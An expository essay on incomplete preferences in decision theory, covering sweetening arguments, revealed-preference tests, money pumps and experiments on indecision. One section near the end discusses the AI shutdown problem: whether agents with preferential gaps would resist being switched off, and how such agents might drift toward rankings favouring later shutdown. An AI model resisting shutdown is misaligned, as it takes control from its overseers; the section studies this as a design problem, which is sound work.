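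Another defence of the unsweetened box is that the tenant is certain she would not prefer the other box if she were fully informed, so she may lack that preference now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we cannot defer to a better-informed self in every respect. For example, the tenant should be indifferent between a draw that gives A+ on heads and A on tails and one that gives A on heads and A+ on tails, even though she will not be indifferent once she knows how the coin landed.

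They also argue that a preference between gambles should rest on the considerations that count for and against the prizes. For quiet, the improved draw gives her 9 or 3 and the plain draw gives her 3 or 8. For closeness, the improved draw gives her 3 or 9 and the plain draw gives her 8 or 3. The improved draw therefore offers better chances on both criteria, even though she can't say which prize is better whichever way the coin lands.

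Francis and Gustafsson add a direct argument that starts with easy comparisons. The tenant clearly prefers A to D. It presumably makes no difference to her whether she gets A on heads and D on tails or the other way round, and the same is true of B and D. The argument then turns to four gambles on a fair die.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | D |
| G2 | D | B | A |
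| G3 | B | D | A |
| G4 | B | A | D |

Each gamble swaps D with A or B in the gamble above it and leaves the remaining prize in place. The sure-thing principle allows her to ignore any result that gives the same prize in both gambles, so she is indifferent between neighbouring gambles. By transitivity, she is also indifferent between G1 and G4. These two pay D on the same results, so she can ignore those results and must be indifferent between A-then-B and B-then-A. Whichever way the coin lands, she prefers what the improved draw pays to what she would get from a draw paying A on heads and B on tails. She must therefore also prefer the improved draw to the plain draw, which pays B on heads and A on tails.

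Doody has a different complaint, that prospectism can forbid an option that is never worse than the alternative and might be better, as in the following case.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G5 | A+ | B+ | A |
| G6 | B | A | A+ |

On a 5 or 6, G6 gives her something she prefers to what G5 gives, and on any other roll the two outcomes are incomparable. Yet both gambles offer A and A+ with the same chances, and the remaining prize is B+ in G5 but only B in G6, so G5 has higher expected utility on every utility function. Doody thinks that knowing G6 cannot turn out worse than G5 and may turn out better is a compelling reason to choose it.

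This reason can produce a cycle. Suppose that on the three pairs of results G7 gives A+, B and A, G8 gives A, A+ and B, and G6 gives B, A and A+. Then G7 is never worse than G8 and sometimes better, and the same is true of G8 compared with G6 and of G6 compared with G7. Yet all three offer the same prizes with the same chances. Doody claims only that choosing such an option is permissible, not that everyone must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson, who use this cycle, reply that the reasons given for the permission are equally reasons for the preference. I think the cycle is a serious problem for Doody's argument, because the supposed advantage comes entirely from how the prizes line up with the faces of the die.

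### A gamble better than any of its prizes

In Hare's case, she does prefer one prize of the improved draw to one prize of the plain draw, since she prefers A+ to A. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, examines the principle of Negative Dominance, which requires only that someone who prefers one gamble to another also prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

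To test the principle, compare the improved draw with E = (5, 5) for certain. The draw is worth 6 at every weight and E is worth 5, so every function in the tenant's set ranks the draw higher. But she prefers neither A+ nor B+ to E, because A+ is worth only 4.8 at w = 0.3 and B+ is worth only 4.8 at w = 0.7. Sets of expected utilities can therefore violate Negative Dominance.

Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, tells the same story about Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and cannot decide whether to give up two of one for four of the other. If she has no preference among keeping what she has and the two possible trades, it would be strange for her to want to trade once a coin decides which trade she makes. She doesn't enjoy gambling, and she will get the result of one trade, not an average of the two.

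Nevertheless, there is a strong argument that she should prefer the gamble. It assumes that she values each score linearly and is neutral about risk, but only for gambles in which a single score varies. Translated to flats, it goes as follows:

1. A coin toss between (9, 5) and (1, 5) varies only in quiet, with a mean of 5. She is therefore indifferent between this toss and E. For the same reason, she is indifferent between E and a toss between (5, 9) and (5, 1).
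2. By Independence, she is indifferent between E and a gamble that gives each of these four flats a probability of one quarter.
3. Improve (1, 5) to (1, 9) and (5, 1) to (9, 1). Each change raises one score and leaves the other alone, so she prefers the new gamble to E.
4. The new gamble consists of two equally likely halves. In one, closeness is 9 and quiet is 5 or 1, which is as good as (3, 9), or B+. In the other, quiet is 9 and closeness is 5 or 1, which is as good as (9, 3), or A+.
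5. By Independence again, the new gamble is as good as the improved draw. She therefore prefers the improved draw to E.

Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance has to reject one of these steps. Lederman shows that this is still true if the tenant is averse to risk, provided that for each gamble on a single score, some flat she could get for certain is exactly as good. It is also still true if she will trade quiet against closeness within limits, as the range from 0.3 to 0.7 allows.

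Lederman's own solution is to weaken Independence. He proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with ordinary expected values for gambles whose prizes are all comparable, and with preferring a gamble that offers better prizes with the same chances. This theory gives the same verdict as Hare's on the sweetened box but allows the tenant not to prefer the improved draw to E. Lederman acknowledges its drawbacks. He has found no simple formula for such preferences. In the theory he constructs, the tenant is not indifferent between E and the four-way gamble in step 2, even though each half of that gamble is exactly as good as E. The usual explanation for violations of Independence, that people value security, does not seem to apply here.

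We could instead keep Independence and enlarge the set of utility functions to include every function that never gives a flat a lower number than a flat it dominates. One of these gives 1 to flats at least as good as E and 0 to the rest. It gives E a 1 and the improved draw a 0, so she no longer prefers the draw. But the same function gives only ½ to the coin toss between (9, 5) and (1, 5), so she is no longer indifferent between that toss and E, and she would have no settled attitude even to gambles on quiet alone.

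Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the fixed package in both respects. She could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the toss without preferring it to either outcome of the toss. In their view, accepting Negative Dominance means fetishizing overall rankings, when she cares about money and time off.

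Lederman answers this kind of reasoning by arguing that averages ignore how the good and bad features are combined. The improved draw has the same mean scores as a toss between (9, 9) and (3, 3), but in the improved draw a high score on one criterion always comes with a low score on the other. It seems reasonable to care about that difference.

Who is right may depend on why the comparison is missing. If the tenant has definite weights but does not know them, she can still be sure that the improved draw is worth 6 by her own standard and E only 5. She should take the draw, so Negative Dominance is wrong in her case. If she has no rate of exchange, the agreement of every weight in a range is a weaker reason to take the draw, because none of those weights is hers.

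## Choosing and trading without a preference

A tenant whose lease is about to end has to live somewhere, even if she cannot rank the flats on offer. Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, called this decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. We can infer something about her preferences from such a choice, but less than economists usually assume.

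### What a single choice shows

Suppose only flats A and B are available and she takes A. If all we know is that she never takes a flat when she strictly prefers another available one, her choice shows only ¬(B ≻ A). To conclude that A ≽ B, we must already know that she can compare the two, which an economist who assumes complete preferences takes for granted. Someone who cannot rank the flats also has to take one of them, as Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, and whichever she takes, a person with complete preferences could have taken it too.

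*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions a common defence of completeness, that people do choose in the end. The defence works if "preference" just means a tendency to choose, which economists call revealed preference. Lederman contrasts this with psychological preference, which is naturally incomplete. But preferences that are complete by definition may not be transitive. The tenant can choose B over A+, A over B, and A+ over A without ever taking a flat she likes less than the alternative. If we read these choices as strict preferences, they form the same cycle that the interviewer produced earlier by reversing her denials. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) describes two ways to model a consumer who behaves like this, either with a complete but intransitive relation that fits her choices or with the transitive but incomplete relation behind them.

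Savage dealt with the problem in 1954 by using the relation "is not preferred to". Like Halldén's negative sense of "equally good", this makes completeness true by definition. But the relation is not transitive for the tenant, because her preferences among A+, A and B violate negative transitivity. Anyone who uses this relation therefore has to defend transitivity rather than completeness.

### Maximal and greatest options

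An option is greatest if it is at least as good as every available option. It is maximal if the agent does not strictly prefer any available option to it. Textbook theories of choice require people to take a greatest option, whereas Sen's approach requires only a maximal one.

| Available flats | Maximal | Greatest |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B, C, D | A+, B | none |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C | none |
| A, A+, C, D | A+ | A+ |
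| A, C, D | A, C | A, C |

Every greatest option is maximal, because if X ≽ Y, then Y ≻ X is false. The converse requires completeness. B is maximal among the five flats because she prefers none of them to B, but B is not greatest because she does not rank it at least as high as A+.

A finite list always contains a maximal option. She can find one by starting with any flat, moving to one she strictly prefers if there is one, and repeating. Strict preference is transitive, so she never returns to an earlier flat and must eventually stop. The flat she ends with can depend on where she starts. She reaches A+ if she starts from A, but stays at B if she starts there.

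On a finite list, a greatest option is at the top of every completion, alone or tied, while a maximal option is at the top of at least one. This makes maximality a permissive standard. For the tenant who puts a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 on quiet, the flat E = (5, 5) is maximal alongside A+ and B, although it does not rank first at any weight in her range. If she uses her weights as well as her preference relation, she has a reason to reject E even though it is maximal.

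### Comparing choices from several menus

Many economists believed that the preferences a person's choices reveal must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, disagreed, and argued that an observer who sees enough choices may be able to tell indifference from indecision. The observer needs to know, for each menu of available flats, every flat the tenant would be willing to take. If she is willing to take any maximal flat, the record looks like this:

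| Menu | Flats she would take |
|---|---|
| A, B | A or B |
| A, C | A or C |
| A, A+ | A+ |
| C, A+ | A+ |
| B, A+ | B or A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+ or B |

The standard test of such a record is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose she would take X from some menu that includes Y. The axiom requires that she would also take X from any other menu that includes X and from which she would take Y. *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental* (Ribeiro 2016) restates the classic theorem that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when they can be explained as taking the greatest options in each menu under some total preorder.

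The tenant fails the test. She is willing to take A when B is available, and she is willing to take B from the menu of A, A+ and B. The axiom therefore requires her to be willing to take A from that menu too, but she isn't, because A+ is on it.

Eliaz and Ok replaced the axiom with a weaker one, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. It requires the tenant to take X from a menu when, for every flat Y she would take from that menu, she would take X from some menu containing Y. From the menu of three, she would take A+ and B. She would take A from some menu containing B, but never from one containing A+, so the weaker axiom does not require her to take A. On a finite list, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when there is a preorder whose maximal options in each menu are the ones the person would take.

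The weaker axiom still rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose a tenant takes A+ over A and A over D, but would take either A+ or D when only those two are available. From all three she would take only A+. These choices violate the axiom. She is willing to take D when A+ is available, and A+ is the only flat she takes from the full menu, so the axiom requires her to be willing to take D from the full menu too. No preorder can explain her choices, because A+ ≻ A and A ≻ D would give A+ ≻ D, and she would then not take D when A+ is available.

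In each of the first two rows of the record, she would take either flat, but the two pairs differ when A+ is available. A and C are interchangeable, because replacing one with the other on any menu changes neither whether she would take it nor which other flats she would take. Ribeiro calls such options behaviourally indifferent. A and B are not interchangeable, because with A+ available she would take B but not A. Eliaz and Ok count two options as incomparable when the person would take either from the pair but the options are not interchangeable on every menu. This test of interchangeability is Halldén's positive test of equal goodness, applied to choices instead of stated preferences.

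Tenants rent one flat at a time, so an observer rarely sees every flat a tenant would be willing to take. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary over time. If a tenant sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A, she could be either indifferent or undecided. If she also varies between B and A+ but always takes A+ over A, she is not indifferent between A and B.

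### What choices cannot settle

Like Halldén's test, the method works only if the list includes a suitable third option. Suppose the only flats are A, B and D. One tenant finds A and B equally good, another cannot rank them, and both prefer A and B to D. Ribeiro uses an example like this to show that two such people make the same choices from every possible menu.

Eliaz and Ok therefore represent people's choices with preorders they call regular. A preorder is regular if, for every incomparable pair, some third option separates the two, meaning that it is strictly ranked against one and incomparable with the other. The tenant's order on the five flats is regular because A+ separates A and C from B, and A separates A+ from B. Without A+, her order would not be regular.

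Mauricio Ribeiro and Gil Riella showed in *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) that this restriction doesn't limit which choices we can explain. In any preorder, we can turn an incomparable pair into a tie whenever the same options are strictly preferred to both and both are strictly preferred to the same options. The new preorder is regular and has the same strict preferences as the old one, so the same options are maximal on every menu. It is also the most complete preorder with those strict preferences.

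Regularity is therefore a convention for assigning labels, and it cannot be tested by observing choices. The method may classify two options as tied merely because no choice contradicts a tie.

A finding of incomparability is better evidence, but it depends on transitivity. Strict preferences alone determine which options are maximal, so any relation with the same strict preferences explains the same choices. One of these is Savage's relation, which is complete but treats B as tied with both A and A+. Like the small-improvement argument, the record of choices does not show whether a person lacks a comparison or has intransitive indifference.

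An observer who cannot choose the menus has an even harder task. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that, without completeness, testing whether a given set of choices fits any preference of this kind is computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. The paper also offers practical tools for incomplete records. Models with incomplete preferences do have empirical support, since *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found that they best explained 22 per cent of its subjects.

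### Trades that leave her worse off

When the tenant takes a maximal flat from a single menu, she cannot end up with one she likes less than another on the menu. This is no longer guaranteed when she makes several choices in a row. Suppose she has A+ and someone offers her B in exchange. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she accepts. Someone then offers her A for B. She does not prefer B to A, so she accepts again. She now has a flat she likes strictly less than the one she started with.

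The loss can be large. If the trader offered a flat scoring (4, 3) instead of A, it would still be quieter than B, and the tenant would lose five points of quiet in two trades. A tenant whose weight on quiet lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can lose at most three points this way if scores are whole numbers. She would accept (6, 3) for B but refuse (5, 3), because B has a higher average than (5, 3) at every weight in her range.

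Ties carry no such risk. If she swaps one flat for another that she finds exactly as good, and that one for a third she finds exactly as good, transitivity guarantees that the third is exactly as good as the first. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, defines the two relations by this difference: trades between options he labels indifferent never lead an agent to an inferior outcome, while trades between options she cannot rank may do so. He also holds that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness. Eliaz and Ok reach a different answer because they rule out intransitive ties.

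In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, Mandler (2025) defines two options as indifferent when the same options rank above each of them and the same options rank below each of them, which amounts to Halldén's positive test. He shows that this is equivalent to a test based on trades, which two options pass if exchanging one for the other never turns a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one.

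An exchange at the end of a sequence shows why. Suppose the agent starts with W and trades her way to X, which is no worse than W. If exchanging X for Y then makes the sequence harmful, she prefers W to Y but not to X, so W is better than only one of them. Conversely, if she prefers some W to Y but not to X, then trading W for X is harmless, and going on to trade X for Y makes the sequence harmful. By the same reasoning, exchanging X for Y at the start of a sequence can make it harmful exactly when some option is worse than X but not worse than Y. In the case of the flats, she prefers A+ to A but not to B, so trading A+ for B and then B for A is harmful. No flat is better than only one of A and C.

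### Does rationality require completeness?

After trading A+ for B and B for A, the tenant would pay something to get A+ back. A trader could charge her a small fee for this exchange and then start the round again. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue for completeness in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. In outline, he argues that a rational person does not knowingly trade her way to something worse than she could have kept. Preferences that permit each trade in the sequence permit her to do this, so something must be wrong with them.

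The obvious reply is that the tenant can remember what she gave up. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, proposed a policy under which an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it strictly disprefers to that option. He defended it in a reply to *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). Under this policy, the tenant may exchange A+ for B, but she must then refuse A.

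As long as she can keep her current flat, the policy never requires her to accept a worse one. If she has followed it so far, it also never requires her to refuse a better one. Suppose she has flat Z and prefers Y, but the policy requires her to refuse Y because she once gave up a flat she prefers to Y. By transitivity, she also prefers that earlier flat to Z, so she already broke the policy when she settled on Z.

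The drawback is that her choices now depend on her past. Suppose two tenants with the same preferences both live in B. One gave up A+ for it, while the other has never had another flat. If someone offers them A, the first must refuse and the second may accept, although their remaining options are identical. Gustafsson rejects this dependence. He defends decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational for an agent to do now depends only on what she can still reach.

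Separability is attractive, since A+ is gone whatever she does, but the person it is meant to persuade has a reason to doubt it. In the tenant's case, as in that of Sartre's student, the fault lies in the pair of choices, and neither choice is a mistake on its own. An assessment that covers only what lies ahead cannot identify that fault. The money pump is therefore a strong argument for completeness for those who accept separability, and a much weaker one for everyone else. According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, Savage, Aumann, Truman Bewley and Mandler are among those who deny that rationality requires completeness.

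The policy also makes her behave more like someone with a complete ranking. After she has given up A+ for B, she refuses A, C and D but may still move between A+ and B. Someone who ranked A+ and B level at the top of the five flats, then A and C, then D, would behave the same way. The resemblance may not last. If she exchanges B for a new flat scoring (10, 3) and later returns to B, she must from then on refuse A+, which she would have accepted before.

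Memory does not help with the reverse trap. Suppose the tenant has A, and someone will offer her B for it and then, if she accepts, A+ for B. If she accepts only trades she strictly prefers, she will refuse B and keep A, although she could have had A+. To avoid this, she has to look ahead. Thornley's more general Caprice Rule avoids both traps. It forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end at least as well on all her utility functions and better on at least one. She may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

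| Rule | Starts with A+, offered B, then A | Starts with A, offered B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| accept every trade she does not disprefer | ends with A | ends with A+ |
| accept only trades she strictly prefers | keeps A+ | keeps A |
| Caprice Rule | ends with A+ or B | ends with A+ or B |

### A dispute about artificial agents

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether a capable agent could keep incomplete preferences. The question matters for the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that does not resist being switched off. Thornley's proposed solution relies on preferential gaps, his term for a lack of preference between two options that remains even if one of them improves slightly. An agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have little reason to interfere with the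 switch.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such gaps tend to disappear. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both, and David ranks it above both. As a pair, they cannot rank anchovy against either, just as the tenant cannot rank B against A or A+. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, the pair can get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

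In a version with flats, a tenant who accepts only trades she strictly prefers starts with flat A or flat B, with equal chances. She then receives one offer, which is B if she has A and A+ if she has B. Without an advance agreement, she refuses either offer and ends with A or B. If she agrees in advance to accept either offer, she ends with B or A+, so her chance of B is still one half, and she has a one-half chance of A+ instead of A.

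When the chances are unequal, she can randomise. If she starts with A only one time in four, accepting every offer would reduce her chance of B from three quarters to one quarter. If she accepts A+ for B only a third of the time, her chance of B stays at three quarters, and the remaining one-in-four chance is again of A+ instead of A.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that an improvement of this kind is available whenever someone prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. Without that pattern, a utility function can already represent the preferences, because every unranked pair can be treated as a tie. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as informal and acknowledge that its agents, oddly, think about the future when they make commitments but ignore it when they trade.

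Thornley replies that an agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule and reach A+ without changing its preferences. An agent that does not look ahead never learns that A+ was available, so missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences. In the remaining case, a designer or training process with foresight shapes an agent without it. Thornley accepts that training might then make incompleteness hard to preserve, but a designer who wants an agent that people can switch off has a reason to preserve it.

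He adds that even such a designer may gain nothing by filling the gap. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations, each with probability ½. In the first, choosing B over A would lead to an offer of A+, and in the second, choosing A over B would lead to an offer of B+. An agent that chooses A with probability *p* misses the improvement with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever *p* is. If the situations instead have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing B reduces the risk of missing the improvement to 0.4, but removes any chance of B+.

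Thornley's proposal has a problem that he calls unsolved. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist a change that would make it prefer Y, because it would later choose what it now disprefers. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to protect the gap, because if it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it does not now disprefer.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal defence of such agents, moved the argument from single trades to whole plans. A critic replied that the drift towards completeness still happens under this defence, but all at the first step. For example, the tenant who starts with A or B and receives one offer has four plans, leaving randomisation aside.

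| Plan | She ends with | A complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| refuse both offers | A or B | none |
| accept only B for A | B | B, A+, A |
| accept only A+ for B | A or A+ | A+, A, B |
| accept both offers | B or A+ | A+, B, A |

Always refusing is the only plan that another plan beats outright, and the only one that fits no completion of her preferences. If she adopts any of the other three, she will act as if she had a complete ranking, so the critic is partly right. But her preferences don't determine which ranking that will be, and, as Thornley emphasises, she may pick differently each time she faces a separate choice between A and B. Which ranking her plan fits hardly matters for a tenant, but it matters a great deal for the shutdown proposal, because an agent's plan might fit a ranking that puts a later shutdown above an earlier one.

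## Experiments that separate indifference from indecision

People usually give up nothing by saying "I can't decide", and someone who is bored or indifferent could say it too. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reviews earlier attempts to deal with this problem. In 2015 Robin Cubitt and colleagues had people compare a gamble with a rising series of cash amounts and let them mark any comparison as unsure. Payment depended only on the amount at which people said they would switch from the gamble to the cash, so marking comparisons as unsure did not affect what they were paid. Of the participants, 87 per cent marked at least one comparison as unsure.

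Attaching consequences to an answer creates a different problem, because people may give the answer to get the consequences. In two experiments in the 1980s by Michèle Cohen and colleagues, the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", and only about 10 per cent of people showed indecision. If a coin toss decides instead, people who like leaving things to chance have a reason to say they are undecided. If people can pay to choose later, some may do so because they hope to learn something in the meantime or dislike choosing, rather than because they are undecided.

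### Admitting indecision about gambles

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, each gamble paid one amount if the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day on a set future date was a verb, and another if it was not. The 639 participants, recruited online, compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. One reference paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In the non-forced version, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they did not know how they ranked them. The forced version offered only the first two answers. Everyone completed both versions, 100 questions in all.

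In the forced version, people received a gamble they had chosen, which is the usual form of payment. In the non-forced version, an algorithm estimated people's preferences from their answers, ignoring every "I don't know", and gave them the gamble it predicted they would choose in a question they had never faced. Someone who was undecided could therefore make the estimate worse by guessing, but not by answering "I don't know".

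About 39 per cent of people reported indecision at least once, and they did so in about 7 per cent of their comparisons, an average of 3.3 questions out of 50. Participants as a whole reported indecision in about 3 per cent of comparisons and ties in 4.5 per cent.

People seem to have used the two answers differently. When both gambles were the same, 93 per cent ranked them equal and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. When the gambles differed, people mostly reported ties if the payoffs were similar and indecision if the payoffs were further apart. Similarly, the tenant ties A with C but cannot rank either against B.

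Response times are weaker evidence. People took 8.8 seconds on average to state a strict preference, 9.7 to report a tie and 10.5 to report indecision, but neither delay was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the forced version, they took about as long over pairs they could not rank (7.7 seconds) as over pairs they could (7.6).

Nielsen and Rigotti also checked the answers against theory. Someone who cannot rank a gamble against the reference should not prefer the reference to an improved version of it that pays more in both cases. When people had a strict preference between the reference and the improved gamble, they preferred the improved gamble 87 per cent of the time. The figure was 89 per cent for gambles they had called equal to the reference, so this check does not separate indecision from indifference. A better check, based on the small-improvement argument, is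 whether people prefer the improved gamble or still cannot rank it. Nielsen and Rigotti's percentages include only strict preferences, so they leave out the pairs that stayed unranked, which would show the difference.

A person may be unable to rank two gambles because she does not know how likely a verb is or how much risk she is willing to take. Among people who were unsure of the probability, 43 per cent reported indecision, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. In another version, about 300 new participants knew that the probability was one third or one half, and 37 per cent of them still reported indecision. Doubts about probability therefore explain little of the indecision.

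The payment scheme leaves some doubt about the 39 per cent. Participants learned little about the algorithm unless they clicked a button for details, and the 27 per cent who clicked were about 7 percentage points more likely to report indecision. They may have been more careful people, or understood better that reporting indecision could not hurt them. In a separate test with 200 people, which hid some payoffs and made others hard to work out, 76 per cent reported indecision at least once. Evidently, most people will report indecision when they have an obvious reason to.

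### What forcing an answer changes

Because people compared most gambles with both references, and the references with each other, their answers could form cycles. In the forced version, 4.0 per cent of choices violated transitivity. In the non-forced version, 1.7 per cent did when Nielsen and Rigotti counted only strict preferences, and 3.3 per cent did when they also counted violations involving ties. The gap between 4.0 and 1.7 per cent overstates how much more consistent the non-forced answers were, because "I don't know" cannot be part of a cycle.

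In the forced version, 29 per cent of the violations involved a pair that the same person had called tied or undecided when allowed to, but so did 22 per cent of the comparisons that satisfied transitivity. Forcing people to choose seems to produce some cycles, as it did in the interviewer's notes about the tenant, but most have another cause.

In the forced version, people reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated in the non-forced version, and 95 per cent of people reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incomplete preferences that people are unaware of, which would raise the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98 per cent. In support, they found that questions with more reversals also tended to have more people reporting indecision, with a correlation of about 0.8.

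This is the weakest inference in their study. Suppose someone states 45 strict preferences and, when she answers again, has a 7 per cent chance of reversing each one by mistake, which is half the observed rate of reversals. She still has a 96 per cent chance of reversing at least one. The correlation does not rule out mistakes either, since pairs of nearly equal value could produce both more mistakes and more genuine doubt. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that random variation in choice could explain the reversals.

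### Paying to postpone a choice

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues charged people for not choosing. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants chose among five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. They saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". Each participant then made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset.

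A winner who had postponed the choice from that menu lost £1 of a £7 payment in the first experiment and 50p of £8 in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6, so postponing was cheaper than picking something at random and changing it later.

The charge should deter indifferent people from postponing, since someone who likes two headsets equally can pick either and keep the money. The researchers compared the data with a model in which a person chooses from a menu if it contains a greatest option and postpones otherwise. In this model, the tenant would choose from a menu of A and C but postpone if the menu were A and B. One participant's answers fitted the model perfectly. This person chose the better headset when the menu contained two inferior ones and either of two better ones, but postponed when both better ones were on the menu.

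Of the 154 people who could postpone, 35 per cent did so at least once, and those who did postponed on nearly half of their menus. The model fitted about 81 per cent of these people better than utility maximisation did, and it fitted 30 per cent perfectly. The comparison favours the model, though, because every postponement counts as an error under utility maximisation.

People who were free to postpone also made more consistent choices. Of these people, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose. But people who choose less often have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test on the same menus. This leaves 61 and 57 per cent, which narrows the gap from 14 points to 4. In a third experiment, which used pairs of money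 lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the groups.

The personality data fit the idea that indecision causes some of the contradictions. In the group that had to choose, 70 per cent of the third who scored as most decisive on a questionnaire were fully consistent, compared with 47 per cent of the least decisive third. The group that could postpone showed no such gap.

It is less certain that people who postponed were undecided. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed even when a menu contained only one headset and there was nothing to decide. The analysis excluded them, which left 86 people in that group. The paper reports that its main results do not depend on the exclusion. The second experiment had no one-headset menus, so it offered no way to identify such people.

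The size of the charge may help to explain this behaviour. A postponement cost money only if the computer selected that menu and the participant won, so the average charge was less than a penny per postponed menu. Participants were just as unlikely to benefit from choosing a better headset, but deciding always took effort. Someone might therefore have postponed just to save effort.

Some people might also have paid to learn more about the headsets. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before the final choice, while in the second they learned nothing new. The rate of postponement did not differ significantly between the two, so curiosity about the headsets was probably not the main reason for postponing.

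### Paying to keep both options

In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer designed an earlier test that closely resembles the small-improvement argument. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, people could commit to a gamble or to a sum of cash, each with a small bonus, or keep both options open without a bonus and choose a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted anyone who preferred to keep both options open as unable to rank the gamble and the cash.

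Indifference alone would not lead anyone to do this. If the tenant had to choose between A and C, she would commit to whichever came with a bonus, gaining the bonus and losing nothing. But a person's circumstances or tastes can change in a week, so someone with complete preferences today may pay to keep the choice open. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) avoids the week's delay in an experiment with 75 decisions about lotteries. Participants who paid to postpone a choice made it at the end of the experiment if the computer drew that decision for payment.

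### Leaving the choice to chance

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, and allowed them to let a random device choose. Half of them used the device more than once. An indifferent person might use the device once, but Cettolin and Riedl argued that using it repeatedly in this series is incompatible with complete preferences.

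Cettolin and Riedl then asked whether people would pay a small amount to randomise. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of the people who repeatedly chose to randomise always refused to pay, and about a third always agreed. Cettolin and Riedl took the refusals to be consistent with incomplete preferences and the payments to show a taste for randomising. The payments are easier to interpret, because someone who pays for a coin toss must want it, whereas a refusal shows only that the person did not value randomising enough to pay for it.

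### Choosing several options at once

The headset experiments recorded at most one choice per menu, so they could not test Eliaz and Ok's model, which requires a list of every option a person would take. The laboratory study mentioned earlier, in which incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22 per cent of subjects, let people select several options from each menu. It combined forced and free choice, and none of the options involved risk.

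The analysis tested each person's decisions against three models in which people maximise stable preferences that may include ties, missing comparisons or both. One of the three explained nearly 60 per cent of people well, usually with a single best-fitting preference relation per person. Ties made up as much as 19 per cent of all possible comparisons on average. This is direct evidence that both ties and missing comparisons occur, but the 22 per cent is a count of best fits, so it may include people who have complete preferences and made a few mistakes that an incomplete relation fits slightly better.

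### Reading indecision from contradictions

Some researchers infer incomplete preferences from unstable choices, without asking people whether they are undecided. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an intuitive attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and when irrelevant details change. On this definition, a person whose answer depends on how the question is asked has no preference between the options.

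One example concerns two hypothetical programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleans it completely for $750,000 a year and one that cleans it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who had to choose, 48 per cent picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and the answers of only 12 per cent implied a preference for the complete clean-up. The result shows that the form of the question affects answers, but because the two groups contained different people, it does not identify anyone who lacked a settled preference.

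*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses contradictions within each person's choices. It analyses an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget 50 times among three accounts. Only one account would pay out, and prices changed from round to round. Two choices contradict each other if the person could have afforded each one in the round when she made the other, with money left over in at least one of those rounds.

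Only 20 people made no contradictory pairs of choices, and the median was four pairs. Dembo and colleagues treat such pairs as failures of completeness, and longer cycles that contain no contradictory pair as failures of transitivity. They found these longer cycles in 25 people (16 per cent), all of whom also made contradictory pairs of choices.

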